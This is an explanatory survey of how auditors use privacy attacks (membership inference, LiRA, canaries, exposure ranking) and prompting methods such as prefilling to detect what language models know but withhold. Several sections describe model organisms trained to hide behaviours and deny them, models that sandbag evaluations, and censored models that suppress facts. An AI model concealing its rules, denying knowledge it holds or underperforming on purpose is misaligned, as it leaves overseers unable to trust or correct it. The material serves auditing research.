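# Using privacy attacks to find out what a language model knows but does not say

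## What does it mean for a model to know something it does not say?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can hold information that it uses but does not state when a user asks for it. Auditors examine models for properties that developers and users may have missed, including this kind of unstated information. Several of their tools come from privacy research, which sought to measure how much a model reveals about its training data.

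In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a small, clean example by further training Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 500 requests for advice on matters such as health and lifestyle. In one version, every reply suited a woman, but the training data never stated the user's gender, so the model had to infer it from the pattern. Other samples taught the model to deny having this information. The trained model gives advice suited to a woman, but when the user asks what her gender is, it says it cannot tell.

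The denial alone doesn't show whether the model knows the user's gender, because a model that didn't know would give the same reply. A second test used two-option questions whose right answer depends on that gender. The original Gemma scored near chance. The retrained model scored about as well as the original did after being told the gender, so it had the information and was using it.

### One model, many voices

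A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software around it picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of these steps:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

A model's reply is one sample from a probability distribution, so the next sample may differ. The model also assigns probabilities to answers it never gives, and anyone who can read those probabilities can use them to study what the model does not say.

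Developers train such a model in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, news, code and forum threads, which produces a base model. In post-training, the developer shows it dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjusts its parameters to make the assistant's replies more helpful, accurate and harmless. The dialogue is still a single string of tokens. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains how special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. This format, called the chat template, is largely a matter of convention. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, descend from the same base model but use different markers. Without the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

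The assistant, then, is a role the model has learned to write. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model from their employer Anthropic, a request for a poem about cats without any chat formatting. The model continued the request as if it were part of a programming notebook file, including a Python version number, and did not write a poem.

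*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) treats the simulation of personas as a hypothesis, and defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives this hypothesis some direct support. It studies activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and finds that patterns of activation for character traits form early in pretraining. Adding these patterns to the finished chat model still shifts its behaviour. However, *Story Imprinting* (2026) points out that fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset) can also instil arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger, which hardly belong to any character from pretraining.

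An auditor who has a model write in another voice may not escape the effects of its training as an assistant. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless probability exercise and a request for help with mass poisoning. The model wrote the outcome leading to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time, whereas its base model, over many variants of the test, typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability.

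### What a model may withhold, and why

A model may withhold a memorised text, a fact, a behavioural rule or a skill, and evidence for one is poor evidence for another. A memorised text is a passage the model can reproduce token for token, even if it can do nothing else with it. A fact can be worded in many ways, and a model that knows it should be able to answer related questions. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami.

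A behavioural rule is a disposition to act in a certain way under certain conditions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to secretly flatter, oppose AI regulation or favour a particular country, and then trained them not to confess it. A model's behaviour may reveal such a rule even when the model leaves it out of its description of itself. A skill is a different kind of knowledge. Philosophers distinguish knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something. A model that can recite a manual on finding software faults may still be unable to find one, so only its performance can show whether it has the skill.

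A model can also fail to say what it knows for several reasons, the simplest being that nobody asked the right question. A model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany under one wording and Hamburg under another. Asking the same question repeatedly does not always help. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions from three open models, none of which had been trained to hide anything. For 9% of the questions, a classifier reading the model's internal states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it in those 1,000 answers.

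Qwen3 models, from the Chinese developer Alibaba, often refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests or Falun Gong, or answer them falsely, but occasionally they answer correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) treats these correct answers as evidence that the models learned the facts and that training suppresses them.

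A model may also stay silent in this way only when it writes as the assistant, because post-training mainly shapes what the assistant writes. Marks and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that can simulate Alice, whose information runs to 2025, and Bob, whose information stops in 2020. If the developer trains the model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might equally learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be truthful, so a detector built to catch a lying character would find nothing, even though the model as a whole still has the results.

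The remaining cause is sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test, either deliberately or because of training to do so. *Propensities Please* (2026) observes that sandbagging is hard to establish because underperformance is relative to a capability that may itself be unknown. In that paper's test, the model reads a note warning that it will lose the capability if it answers more than ten questions correctly. A wrong answer counts as sandbagging only if a second model reads the whole transcript, including the reasoning, and judges the error deliberate.

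Clinical psychologists use forced-choice tests to catch patients who feign memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers scores at chance, so a score well below chance shows that the patient knows them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform. The models mostly shifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option. A low score alone, even a suspicious one, may therefore be weak evidence of what such a model knows.

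### When knowledge counts as withheld

Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions of knowledge and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who preferred different ones. The most useful for an audit is the pragmatic definition, drawn from the philosopher J. L. Austin. It counts a belief as knowledge if the belief also supports correct predictions about related matters. This definition suits an audit because it focuses on how information is used, and a model can use information that it denies having.

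As a working test, knowledge counts as withheld only if it meets two conditions. It must show somewhere other than in the model's ordinary answer, whether in another output, in how the model carries out a task, or in its internals. And the procedure used to elicit the knowledge must not have supplied it.

Gekhman and colleagues give a stricter, fully formal definition for facts. They collect correct and incorrect answers to a question, score each answer using the model, and define knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. A value of 1 means the model ranks every pair correctly. Hidden knowledge exists when some method of scoring answers from the model's internals gives a higher value than every method that uses its output probabilities, by a margin too large to be noise. On their questions, the average relative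 gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for a Llama model to 57% for a Gemma model. Under this definition, a fact is not hidden if a different way of reading the output probabilities would reveal it, but an auditor would still call it withheld if the model denies it in conversation.

The internal score in the second part of the test comes from a trained classifier. The definition also requires that the classifier's training data exclude the fact in question. Otherwise, the classifier might have learned the fact from that data even if the model doesn't know it.

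Cruder methods can fail in the same way. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a half-sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips. The opening words presupposed a secret goal, so the model made one up to fit. Making paperclips is a familiar goal for dangerous AIs in stories, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have produced it.

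### What an auditor can reach

Three families of privacy attack recur in this work. Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training set. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where an outsider could use published statistics to work out whether a given genome was in the database. Extraction shows how much training text, including private details, an outsider can get a model to output. The divergence attack is designed to push a chat model out of its dialogue format, after which the model sometimes outputs training text that it would not produce as an assistant.

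Which of these an auditor can use depends on access.

| What the auditor can do | Methods this allows |
|---|---|
| Send messages and read the replies | Rewording and repeating questions; extraction and divergence attacks by ordinary message |
| Write the start of a turn, or leave out the chat template | Prefilling (writing the first words of a turn and sampling the rest); user persona sampling (having the model write the user's turn); completion (sampling the continuation of raw text) |
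| Read token probabilities | Standard forms of membership inference; ranking of answers the model does not give |
| Read or change activations | Classifiers trained on activations; tools that translate activations into words; steering |
| Hold the weights, with permission to train | Fine-tuning the model to bring out a fact or skill, and everything above |

The rows do not form a strict hierarchy. For instance, a company may let customers fine-tune a model through its servers without showing them any activations.

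It is safer to describe the access itself than to rely on the usual labels. A black-box method uses only inputs and outputs, and a white-box method reads or changes activations or weights, but "grey-box" has at least three meanings. Wu and Cao use it to mean that the attacker has part of the training data. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) use it for limited access to internals, including token probabilities and ordinary fine-tuning, in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for cases where an investigator has the logs and system prompts of a deployed product but not the model itself.

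Most outside auditors have little of this access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access is typical of current third-party evaluations. Some features that auditors could use to learn more are also being removed. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* taught developers to use prefilling as an everyday way to fix the format of a reply. *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* shows that by April 2026 the software firm Agno was adapting its product because Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefilling. According to an error message from OpenAI's interface, which a developer posted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, token probabilities are not supported with reasoning models.

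Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators would miss fewer dangerous capabilities if they had deeper access to models. They acknowledge that token probabilities, for example, can help an outsider reconstruct details of a model's architecture. Among other safeguards, they propose letting evaluators test models through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

### Why auditors build models with known secrets

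An auditor who finds no hidden trait in a commercial model cannot tell whether the model has none or the audit missed it. Researchers therefore test audit methods on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known hidden trait. The gender-concealing Gemma is one example. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the models not to confess to them. The training against confession was necessary because many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked after the first round of training.

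*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) turned the idea into a contest. A red team built a set of models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they underperformed on purpose. A blue team had to identify those models without knowing how any of the set were trained. To win outright, the blue team had to assign at least 90% credence to sandbagging for every model that did it and no more than 50% for any model that did not. It also had to support each identification with evidence that a referee could follow.

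Model organisms need to be checked to confirm that they show their documented behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Each had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B. Seven passed, so a method that fails on one of the other six may have had little to detect.

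An experiment can also make the secret too easy to find. In an early draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model only on the secret material, which left traces throughout the activations and made white-box methods look unrealistically good. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. Casademunt and colleagues studied the censored Qwen3 models partly because nobody had implanted the censorship for an experiment. But they cannot be certain what those models know. Their list of true facts came from a different, uncensored model, so if Qwen3 never mentions one of the facts under any method, it may be withholding the fact or may never have learned it.

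## How does membership inference work, and how reliable is it on language models?

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, found that membership inference could reveal which records had been used to train classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One of their tasks used hospital discharge records, where a record's presence in the training data is sensitive because it shows that the person was a patient. An auditor can instead use the test to look for the source of a fact or behavioural rule that a model seems to hide. If a document describing the fact or rule turns out to have been in the training data, it is a likely source.

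### From a loss threshold to LiRA

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) treats membership inference as a hypothesis test. The attacker has one finished model and must decide whether it was trained on a dataset that includes the text x or on a dataset of the same kind that lacks x. To decide, the attacker computes a score from the model's output and compares it with a threshold.

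The simplest score is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a text of N tokens, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token:

ℓ(x) = −(1/N) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_N | x₁, …, x_{N−1})]

A token with probability 0.5 contributes about 0.7 to the loss before averaging, and a token with probability 0.01 contributes about 4.6, so texts with many improbable tokens have a high loss. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the loss attack predicts that a text x was in the training data when ℓ(x) is below a threshold.

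Loss can be a misleading sign of membership because some texts are easier than others for any model to predict. A page of proverbs may have a low loss even if it was never in the training data, while a list of serial numbers may have a high loss even if it was. Carlini and colleagues tested the loss attack on an image classifier, using an equal mix of members and non-members. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which should have been the most likely members. It was reliable only at identifying non-members, which made up all of the 1% with the highest loss.

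A reference model can correct for difficulty. The attacker runs x through a second model and subtracts:

s(x) = ℓ_target(x) − ℓ_reference(x)

A clearly negative value means that the target's loss is lower than the general difficulty of the text would explain. Ideally, the second model, or reference model, is trained on similar data that does not contain x. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found that this is hard to arrange because developers all collect text from the same web. Most of the reference models they tried worked poorly. A correction that takes less compute divides the loss by the text's compressed size, since predictable text also compresses well.

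Min-K%, a method from Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, needs no second model. It rests on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probabilities, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them. The attacker keeps only the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

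Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the k% least likely tokens

E is the number of tokens kept. Shi and colleagues settled on k = 20, so the score of a 100-token passage is the average over its 20 most surprising tokens. A higher score suggests that the passage was in the training data.

LiRA, the likelihood-ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues developed, measures the difficulty of each text directly:

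1. Draw many random training sets, half of them with x and half without, and train a model on each one, in the same way as the target.
2. Compute the loss on x under every model. This gives one group of values for the models that trained on x and another for those that did not.
3. Fit a normal distribution to each group, with means μ_in and μ_out and variances σ²_in and σ²_out.
4. Compute the target's loss on x, and divide its density under the first distribution by its density under the second.

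Λ(x) = N(ℓ(x); μ_in, σ²_in) / N(ℓ(x); μ_out, σ²_out)

The attack guesses "member" when this ratio exceeds a threshold. For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues replace the loss with log(p/(1−p)), where p is the model's confidence in the right answer, because its values are closer to normally distributed.

Suppose that the loss on a text averages 2.8 in models that trained on it and 3.0 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 2.8, that loss is about seven times as probable for a model that trained on the text. For an easier text with averages of 1.50 and 1.52 and the same spread, a loss of 1.50 is almost equally probable either way, so it provides almost no evidence of membership. The plain loss attack would still flag the easier text first because its loss is lower.

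The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem of statistics, gives a theoretical reason for using a ratio. It shows that no test with the same rate of false alarms catches more members than one that uses the ratio of the exact likelihoods under the two hypotheses. LiRA approximates this test, since it reduces each model to one number and assumes normal distributions. Its drawback is the computation needed to train all those models. An offline version reduces this computation by training only models without x, ahead of time, and measuring how unusual the target's value would be among them. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says that LiRA is still widely regarded as the best black-box attack when false alarms must be very rare.

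### Hits and false alarms

A test's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and researchers often summarise a test by the area under that curve, the AUC. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

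Average accuracy can hide whether an attack identifies anyone with confidence. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first gives a definite answer about anyone. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By this measure, even LiRA performed poorly on language. Against a small GPT-2 model that had gone through its training sentences 20 times, LiRA identified 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the loss attack identified 0.1%, no better than chance.

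Suppose an auditor has 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, and a test with a 5% true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The test flags 5 of the 100 members and 9 of the 900 non-members. Most of the flagged documents are false alarms, even though the test flags members at five times the rate of non-members. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and the same true-positive rate, it would flag 5 members and about one non-member. The proportion of members also matters. If 500 of the documents were members, the original test would flag 25 members and 5 non-members.

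### Why early successes did not hold up

To score an attack, researchers need texts they know are in the training data and texts they know are not. Developers often keep their data secret, so Shi and colleagues relied on dates. Their benchmark, WikiMIA, uses 394 Wikipedia articles on events from before 2017 as members and 394 articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. It is meant for models released between those dates. Averaged over five models, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.72, against 0.67 for the plain loss.

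But old and new articles also differ in ways unrelated to the model. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built "blind" attacks that never query a model. At a 5% false-positive rate on WikiMIA, checking whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 identified 52.3% of members, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified 94.7%. The best published attack that used the model identified 43.2%.

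Blind attacks also did better on the other seven datasets that Das and colleagues examined. In one collection of research preprints, they guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited dated from before 2022. This rule identified 10.6% of members with no false positives. Members and non-members could still be told apart when their dates were only one month apart, because preprints from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a particular conference template. An attack that does worse than a word count may still detect something from the model, but this kind of benchmark cannot show that it does.

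Duan and colleagues took members and non-members from the same sources instead. They attacked Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on a public text collection called the Pile. No attack reached an AUC above 0.6, except on code from GitHub. They attribute this to the size of the training data and to the models being trained on most of it only about once. Language is also repetitive, which makes members and non-members harder to tell apart. In Wikipedia articles outside the training data, an average of 32.5% of seven-word sequences appeared inside it.

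Even a held-out part of the same collection can differ from the training part if someone removes duplicates from only one of them. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using snapshots that Pythia's developers saved during training. The training order was random, so the text used before a given step and the text used after it come from the same distribution. Blind classifiers scored at chance on this split. None of six published attacks, including the plain loss and Min-K%, did significantly better than chance, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 on models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Researchers still use benchmarks based on dates. For example, *Gap-K%* (2026), which proposes a new score built from token probabilities, uses WikiMIA as one of its two test sets.

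### What the strongest attack achieves

These poor results come from attacks that save compute by not training large sets of reference models. To test whether the fault lay in the attacks or in the nature of language models, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA with large sets of reference models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used over 20 billion tokens of web text to train the reference models. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a pool of texts, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

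Each attack used 128 reference models, since doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%. In the main experiment, each model was trained on its data once, with 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio a well-known scaling rule recommends.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of LiRA | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

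LiRA did better than chance at every model size, but its AUC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues had expected it to perform roughly equally well across sizes, and they offer only tentative explanations for the uneven results. When they held the training set size at about 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

Repetition made a bigger difference. The AUC was 0.620 for a 44-million-parameter model trained once on its whole dataset, and 0.744 for the same design trained twice on half the data. For a 140-million-parameter model, it rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes through the data. This suggests that membership inference should work better on fine-tuning data, which is usually small and often repeated. The secrets of most model organisms come from this kind of data. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) supports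 this, reporting detection scores of 0.995 or higher for the plain loss attack on fine-tuning text from five sources.

Membership inference is less reliable on single texts than one would expect from its average performance. In one experiment, 713 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest were members, so even its most confident decisions were wrong 29% of the time. Random picks would have yielded about 500 members, since half of the pool were members. Some decisions changed when Hayes and colleagues retrained the models with the data in a different order. In a revised version of their paper, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), they report that many such decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. Longer texts and texts that came late in training tended to be easier to identify.

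The researchers also checked whether the 713 members could be extracted. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and measured the probability of the next 50. For the member that was easiest to extract, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the passage at least once. A text can leave a statistical trace in a model that is practically unable to reproduce it, so a positive membership test does not show that the model holds the content in usable form.

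Membership inference is more likely to work on a whole collection of documents than on a single page. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combine the weak scores of many paragraphs to judge whether a document or collection was in the training data. They argue that membership inference works on language models only when it pools evidence from multiple documents.

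### Working from text alone

Loss, Min-K% and LiRA all need token probabilities. The n-gram coverage attack of Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, needs only the model's written output. (An n-gram is a run of n words.) The attacker gives the model the opening of a document, samples many continuations and compares each one with the document's real ending. One measure of similarity is coverage:

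Cov_L = (words of the real ending that lie in a shared run of at least L words) / (all words of the real ending)

If the real ending has 200 words and 30 of them lie in such runs, coverage is 0.15. The attacker then combines the coverage values for all the continuations, for example by taking the highest, and compares the result with a threshold. Sampling more continuations tends to improve the attack.

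On WikiMIA, this attack scored 0.64 against a version of GPT-3.5, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge the benchmark's date problem but note that few other ways exist to test closed models. They also built a harder test set from older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia summaries, which keeps the topics similar.

GPT-4o and other recent models were more resistant, which Hallinan and colleagues interpret as a sign that privacy protection is improving. These models may also have learned not to recite text they have memorized. A low coverage score is therefore weak evidence that knowledge is absent in an audit of withheld knowledge.

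### Why a positive result does not prove training

Even a striking score cannot prove that a production model trained on a particular text, according to Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. Their reason is that nobody can work out the false-positive rate, which they define as

FPR = Pr[the test flags x | the developer trained the model without x]

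The probability here is over all the ways the training could have turned out. To estimate it, an accuser would have to train the same model many times without the text x. An outsider can't do this because they don't know the rest of the data or the exact training procedure, and even if they did, repeatedly training a large model would be prohibitively expensive.

The usual substitute is to count false alarms on other texts known to be outside the training data. This measures how often a test wrongly flags many texts on one model, but the false-positive rate for a text x depends on how often the test would flag x across many possible models trained without it. Zhang and colleagues give an artificial example. Suppose that, without training on x, a model's loss on x is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A test that flags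 any loss below 0.5 will never raise a false alarm on the other texts, but its false-positive rate on x is 50%.

An author might instead compare the published text with unpublished versions of it. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the books from the training data, the model would probably still give the real text a lower loss than the "Leo Osborne" version, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter. Rowling would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on her books.

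That result may still be useful to an auditor looking for withheld knowledge. The model has learned about Harry Potter, wherever it got the information, and its probabilities may reveal a fact even when they cannot identify the source. Membership tests can also miss texts that were in the training data. Duan and colleagues changed a few tokens in such texts, and existing attacks then classified them as non-members, often more confidently than they did real non-members. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased training text can keep its sensitive content without matching the original wording. A negative membership test on one document is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the facts in it.

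The objection no longer holds when the auditor controls the training. Someone who builds a model organism can train control models on the same data minus the secret document, and so observe directly how a model behaves without having seen it. Zhang and colleagues accept membership inference in such controlled settings, and also as a filter in extraction attacks, where a false alarm requires only an extra check.

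### Planted strings and verbatim recovery

For production models, Zhang and colleagues recommend tests whose false-positive rate follows from a random choice made before training. One of them uses a canary, a meaningless string that the owner of a text plants in it. The owner first fixes a set 𝒳 of possible strings, such as all nine-digit numbers, and draws one at random. The owner then publishes the text with that string, perhaps hidden in the code of the web page. Once the model exists, the owner computes its loss on every string in 𝒳, or on a large random sample, and ranks the strings from lowest loss to highest. The test is positive if the planted string is among the first k. Its false-positive rate has a simple bound:

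FPR ≤ k / |𝒳|

If the model did not train on the canary, its ranking of the strings does not depend on which one the owner drew. At most k strings can hold the first k places, so the chance that the owner drew one of them is at most k divided by the size of the set. With 1,000 possible strings and k = 10, the bound is 1%. The owner can calculate this bound without retraining the model or knowing the rest of its training data.

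The canary method requires a string that is drawn truly at random and influences nothing else on the web, so a meaningless number works but the name of a famous character does not. The method cannot be applied to text that was already published without a canary. Its bound limits only false alarms, so the test can still miss a page that the model trained on, since the model may well not have retained the string. A statistical watermark spreads the same idea over many words by slightly shifting the word choices throughout a text according to a random key.

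The other route is to make the model output the text itself. If 𝒫 is the set of prompts the auditor tries and 𝒰 is the set of plausible outputs, all about equally likely beforehand, then roughly

FPR ≲ |𝒫| / |𝒰|

A model's output is evidence that a text was in its training data if the model would be very unlikely to produce that text by chance. If an auditor tries 1,000 prompts and the model produces a particular random string of 20 digits that none of them contained, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence, because hardly any other continuation is plausible, and neither is repeating a string from the prompt. For ordinary prose, nobody can count the plausible outputs, so researchers follow rules of thumb. The passage should be long, around 50 tokens, and hard to predict, and the prompts should be short or unrelated to it. Zhang and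 colleagues note that extraction studies following such rules have reported no false positives. But the test is far less sensitive than LiRA. Hayes and colleagues found no meaningful probability of extracting any of the 713 training texts that LiRA had correctly identified.

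## Can a model's probabilities show knowledge that its answers leave out?

Membership inference tests whether a particular text was in the training data, but an auditor looking for withheld knowledge wants to know whether the model holds a fact. A text can be in the training data without the model holding the fact it states, and the model can hold that fact without having been trained on that text.

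A model can learn a fact that no training text states. Cywiński and colleagues trained a "Taboo" model to play a guessing game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Its 300 training conversations don't contain the word either, so the model had to infer it from the hints. A membership test would therefore find no document that states the secret.

A model can also make poor use of a text it was trained on. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, trained a model on the Harry Potter books and scored its output from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct text. The model scored 99.8 when continuing passages from the books, but only 59.4 when answering questions about them. A comparable model that had not trained on the books scored 28.9 on the questions. The trained model's lower score on questions may be partly due to the measure, which penalises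 correct answers that are worded differently.

Token probabilities can still help with the question about facts. The auditor has to score possible answers instead of documents.

### Exposure: ranking a secret among its alternatives

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) developed a way to use a text-completion model's probabilities to test whether it had memorised a secret that one user had typed, such as a card number. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so they compared a secret only with alternatives of the same form.

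The set-up is that of the canary test. The researcher plants a random string in the training data, such as nine digits after the words "The random number is", and later ranks all the possible strings from most to least probable under the model. If R is the set of candidates, then

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and the true secret ranks fourth. Its exposure is log₂(1,024) − log₂(4) = 10 − 2 = 8 bits, out of a maximum of 10. A randomly drawn secret that the model had never seen would rank fourth or higher with probability 4/1,024, or about 0.4%. In general, such a secret would reach a given exposure or higher with probability 2^(−exposure). Exposure therefore expresses the false-positive bound of the canary test in bits.

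Carlini and colleagues derive the measure from how much a model reduces the number of guesses needed to find the secret. Someone would need about 512 guesses on average without the model and 4 with its ranking. This is a reduction by a factor of 128, or 7 bits, and the definition adds one bit to simplify the formula.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on 5 megabytes of financial news plus one planted number. The network ranked that number first among a billion candidates, an exposure of about 30 bits. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit. Yet always picking the most likely next digit would not have produced the planted number, because it began with 2 and the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0. Ranking candidates by probability can therefore reveal a secret that the model's ordinary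 output does not.

Exposure can also detect memorisation too weak for extraction. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests text to people writing emails, was trained on about a billion word sequences. A phrase that researchers had inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits. This ranked it in roughly the top thousandth of the alternatives, still far too low for their extraction methods to recover it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) also uses exposure on fine-tuned models, because comparing the true code with other codes can detect slight memorisation when the generated answers show none.

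### Leaked test questions

A random draw can also help an auditor find out whether a model trained on a test's questions, which may make its score overstate its skill. Suppose a test's author writes four equivalent versions of each of 100 questions, publishes one version of each at random and keeps the others private. A model that never saw the test should give the published version the highest probability for about 25 questions. The chance that it would do so for 45 or more is below 1 in 10,000, so a result that high would be strong evidence that the model trained on the published questions.

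Most existing tests have no unpublished versions. An auditor can write paraphrases later, but these may differ in style from the originals, and the model may favour the originals for that reason alone. Hallinan and colleagues describe an earlier method that asks the model to choose between a document and its paraphrases, which doesn't require token probabilities.

An auditor could also pool membership scores over the whole test. But *RepoMark* (2025), which studies the use of code repositories as training data, notes that a real audit lacks the known members and non-members that researchers use to set thresholds, so it has no guarantee about false positives. Even a sound positive result shows only that the model saw the questions, so the auditor needs new questions to find out whether the model can solve problems of that kind.

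### Ranking the possible answers to a withheld fact

Suppose that a company fine-tunes a model on internal documents and trains it to deny knowing where the next factory will be. An auditor lists 1,024 towns and computes the probability of each as a continuation of "The new factory will be in". The auditor also has a control model, which the company trained in the same way but without the documents about the factory. The invented results might look like this:

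| Town | Rank in the suspect model | Exposure | Rank in the control model | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1 | 10 bits | 1 | 10 bits |
| Tampere | 4 | 8 bits | 256 | 2 bits |

London comes first in both models because its name is so common in text. Tampere is the better lead, since it gains 6 bits in the model that may have seen the documents.

The 0.4% figure from the earlier example holds only for a secret that someone drew at random and that the tester can name in advance, so it does not apply here. Four of the 1,024 towns will always have an exposure of at least 8 bits, whatever the model has learned. An auditor who doesn't know the answer will look for the town that gained most, and the largest of 1,024 differences may be large by chance. Training several control models would show how large these differences get between models that all lack the fact.

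The ranking can't reveal a town that is missing from the list. The auditor also needs the probability of every candidate, which a service may not provide if it returns only the few most likely tokens at each step. A candidate's wording also affects its rank. Long names tend to get lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies in another probability, and "NYC" and "New York City" split the probability of one answer.

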